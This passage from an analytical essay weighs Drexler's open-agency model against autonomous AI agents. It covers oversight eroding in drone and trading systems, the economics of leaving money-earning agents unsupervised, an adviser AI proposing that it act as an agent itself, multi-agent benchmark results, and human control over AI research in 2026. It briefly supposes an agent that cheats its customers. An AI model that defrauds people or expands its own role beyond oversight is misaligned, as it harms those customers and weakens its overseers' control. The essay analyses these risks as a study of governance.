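He also suggests that a strategy could explicitly allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". This weakens his case more than he acknowledges. A general who tells a system to do whatever an emergency requires is letting the system choose the strategy for that emergency. Approving responses in advance keeps people in control only if the approved responses are specific, which is possible when planners know roughly what attack to expect.

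People can also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Gwern reports that the US Air Force found it very hard to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure was leading overseers to approve actions without really reviewing them. Gwern also reports that by 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

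High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, fits Drexler's division better. The blog Bayesian Investor, whose writer is sympathetic to Drexler, proposes that people and AI systems finish all learning and strategic decisions before deploying a trading program. The program would then only react to patterns in numbers, while a separate process improved the next version. In an online discussion of Gwern's argument, someone who works in the industry similarly said that trading systems are among the most autonomous AI in use but can take only a very limited range of actions.

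Such limits do not prevent every accident. In the 2010 flash crash, American share prices collapsed briefly. Regulators concluded that trading programs operating without human supervision had contributed to the crash, although others credit the same kind of program with the quick recovery. Each program may have had a narrow task, and the harm came from many of them acting at once.

### An agent that earns money by itself

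Gwern writes that nobody really wants excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds. People want "a money pump spitting cash at us". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains that companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Another reader of Drexler's 2023 review accepted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but thought that someone who simply wanted more money would still enormously value an agent that earned it with little or no supervision.

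In Section 14 of his report, Drexler warns that people may well build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as maximising money. He says these agents pose particularly difficult problems, but doesn't explain how the services model would discourage anyone from building one.

The appeal of a single agent depends partly on the price of human attention. Suppose checking a decision costs *c* and has a probability *p* of stopping a serious mistake that would cost *L*. The check is worth paying for if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the foundation's board costs $50,000 for its month of meetings and has a 1 per cent chance of stopping a $200 million mistake, the meetings are worth $2 million on average. But if an agent earns $30 a day selling second-hand books, half an hour of daily supervision at $50 an hour would use up most of its earnings, and its owner might sensibly skip it.

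This sum includes only the owner's potential losses. If the bookselling agent cheats its customers, they bear most of the loss. Competition therefore gives people the most reason to leave agents unsupervised when each decision is small or when someone else bears the losses from mistakes. Section 27 is about senior decision makers with a great deal at stake, and its argument is much weaker for owners in these situations.

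Even an owner who cares about the risks may run out of attention. Bayesian Investor gives the example of a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, the owner can still set every policy, but this takes most of the owner's time. With thousands, the owner has to trust employees to balance taste against health. An owner who wants a still larger business stops managing and invests in many companies, mostly rewarding whichever makes the most profit.

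The blogger would not want a human-level AI to choose a money pump, because it probably couldn't tell one that fails gracefully from one that collapses like Bernie Madoff's fraud. But the blogger admits to once being inexperienced enough to choose a dangerous one. The blogger also won't bet that services under human control will remain competitive.

### Does acting make a system smarter?

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than systems that only give advice, because an agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. For example, researchers who analyse a clinical trial as results arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Gwern adds a simple proof that an agent does at least as well as an adviser, because it can match the adviser by declining to act. The proof assumes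 that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

This argument is against "tool AI", an idea that Holden Karnofsky developed in 2011 and 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An open agency is not a tool in this sense, because its executors act. The foundation's chemistry system can choose its next experiment based on the last one and gain most of the advantages that Gwern describes.

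The same kind of proof can also support Drexler's argument. A foundation that runs an open agency can give any task to a single agent when that works best, so it need not do worse on the task itself. But it still has to pay for separate proposals, criticism and choice above the level of the task, and it has to judge correctly which tasks to divide.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that an adviser looking for the best plan should consider all the resources its client controls, including the adviser itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the adviser carry out the work as an agent. In an open agency, the board would receive this as a proposal and could refuse it or give the work to a different model, even though letting the adviser act might be the most efficient plan.

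### What happens when several agents share a task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured some of the costs and benefits of dividing work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in teams, on six sets of tasks, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the others, a coordinating agent assigned and checked the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined these two methods. This table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change when a team did the work.

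| Tasks | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Best of the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Computer administration and similar work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

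The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent, but results ranged from an 80.8 per cent gain to a 70 per cent loss and depended largely on the structure of the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed a firm's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent its budget discussing a job that needed only the third agent.

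Teams that checked their members' work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average. They also took more turns, with a coordinated team averaging 27.7 per task and a single agent 7.2. The single agent achieved about three times as much success per token, the unit of text that models process and companies charge for. That figure is hard to reconcile with the matched budgets, unless the budgets excluded messages between agents.

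Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this is right, better models will make teams less useful. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers calculated it by dividing two estimates, one of which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They used only 20 tasks per configuration for software repair and computer administration, so differences of a few percentage points there mean little.

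A theoretical argument in Tran and Kiela (2026), *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, helps to explain why handing work over can hurt. Let *C* be everything the first agent knows, *M* the message it passes on, and *Y* the correct answer. Since the agent writes *M* using only *C*, the message cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

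Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first agent could work out anything the second could work out from the message, by writing the same message and following the same reasoning. An ideal single agent therefore never does worse than a team that passes messages.

Real models overlook facts in long documents and get distracted by irrelevant text, so a single agent may effectively work from a damaged copy of *C*. A good summary could be more useful than that copy without violating the inequality, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents in such cases.

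Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require several facts in sequence, using four models and giving both the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents got 39.0 per cent right on average, and the best kind of team, a debate, got 38.0 per cent. Four agents with separate roles, including a sceptic who looked for pitfalls, got 36.5 per cent. Teams did better than single agents with only 100 tokens, though Tran and Kiela say that no system reasoned usefully with so few. The differences at 500 tokens are small, so the result is better evidence that dividing the work brings no gain without extra tokens on such questions than that it does much harm.

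Anthropic, by contrast, reports better results from several agents than from one. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature in which a lead agent plans a search and sends out other agents to look in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, the system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. When asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

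But the test was private, and Anthropic did not hold spending equal. It reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team typically uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate public test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90 per cent for complex queries. The team was faster and better but more expensive, and Anthropic recommends such systems only when the task is valuable enough to justify the expense. It advises against them when all the agents need the same context, and gives most coding as an example.

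The foundation could use both approaches. Separate agents could search the literature on twelve candidate molecules, because one agent's findings hardly affect the others' work. One agent with the full record should probably handle a chemist's twenty-step synthesis, because each step depends on what went wrong in the last.

### Dividing labour without dividing authority

The Anthropic system divides labour among several copies of a model about as far as any open agency would, but it doesn't give different parties the power to propose, criticise, approve and carry out a plan. Once the user has chosen the question, the lead agent makes nearly every choice. It writes the plan, assigns the searches, decides when the results are good enough and writes the answer. A separate agent then matches the claims to sources, but nobody independent reviews the plan before work starts.

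The other two studies also compared ways of dividing labour. Some teams had a coordinator that both assigned the work and judged it. One had a sceptic that could only advise the agent that wrote the final answer. None of the experiments let an outside party reject a plan before anyone acted on it, so they cannot show how much an open agency would gain or lose from such a veto.

Separating authority may add much less overhead than dividing labour. The overhead of divided labour grows with the number of steps at which agents exchange messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of six would need 69 turns and a team of ten 157, against about seven for one agent. The foundation's critics do not need to talk to each other. If all four read all twelve plans, and each plan is 20,000 tokens long, they would read 960,000 tokens in total. That would add about 0.2 per cent to the laboratory systems'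 token use if those systems used 500 million tokens in the first year. Most of the overhead would be the month that the board takes to decide.

Drexler's limits on communication therefore save money as well as making collusion harder. But by the inequality, a critic that receives only part of the record can do no better than that part allows.

Using models from different developers can also make a team perform worse. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web searches, some with stronger and weaker models from one company and some with models from several. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used the strong model throughout. In debates among equals, mixing raised scores by two points. The foundation may still want a critic from another company because it makes different mistakes, but these results suggest keeping weaker models out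 of teams that do the work under a coordinator.

### Who made the choices in 2026?

In July 2026, one engineer used about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. These numbers describe how the labour was divided, but not who held authority. That depends on who decided the port was worth doing, who could reject a change, and whether the tests came from the same models that wrote the code. One person who divides an eight-hour day equally among 50 workflows has less than ten minutes for each. The engineer in such a project can set the goal and judge the result, but software has to make most of the choices in between, whether through independent critics or the systems doing the work.

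AI companies' own research is a more direct test of section 27, because it is valuable, competitive and made up largely of computation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is rough, because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Claude probably does much of the proposing and executing on the projects it leads, while people supervise the work and keep the power to stop it. The percentage does not measure how much independent criticism the plans receive.

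OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) separates the agent's work from people's more explicitly. By its own measurements, OpenAI had built what it calls an automated research intern, which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

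So far, people at both companies appear to have kept making the highest-level choices despite strong competitive pressure, which supports Drexler's forecast. But the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and from a period when their systems still needed frequent help. The forecast would face a harder test if the systems no longer needed that help. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

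Drexler's argument for that forecast also depends on a condition. He writes that giving up control brings growing risks "absent high confidence" that AI will consistently choose as people would want. A long run of successful projects could create that confidence whether or not it was justified. Managers below the senior level also lose time waiting every week, and each can save time by letting a system lead one more project.

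The forecast also gives little indication of how large a delegated task can become. A laboratory's director might choose five research directions a year and leave everything else to AI. That would satisfy section 27, even though dozens of people once chose which experiments to run within each direction. If AI systems also drafted the list of directions, the director would be like a board that sees three plans out of twelve thousand. To find out how much strategic control people still have, one would need to know how often they reject or change the systems' suggestions.
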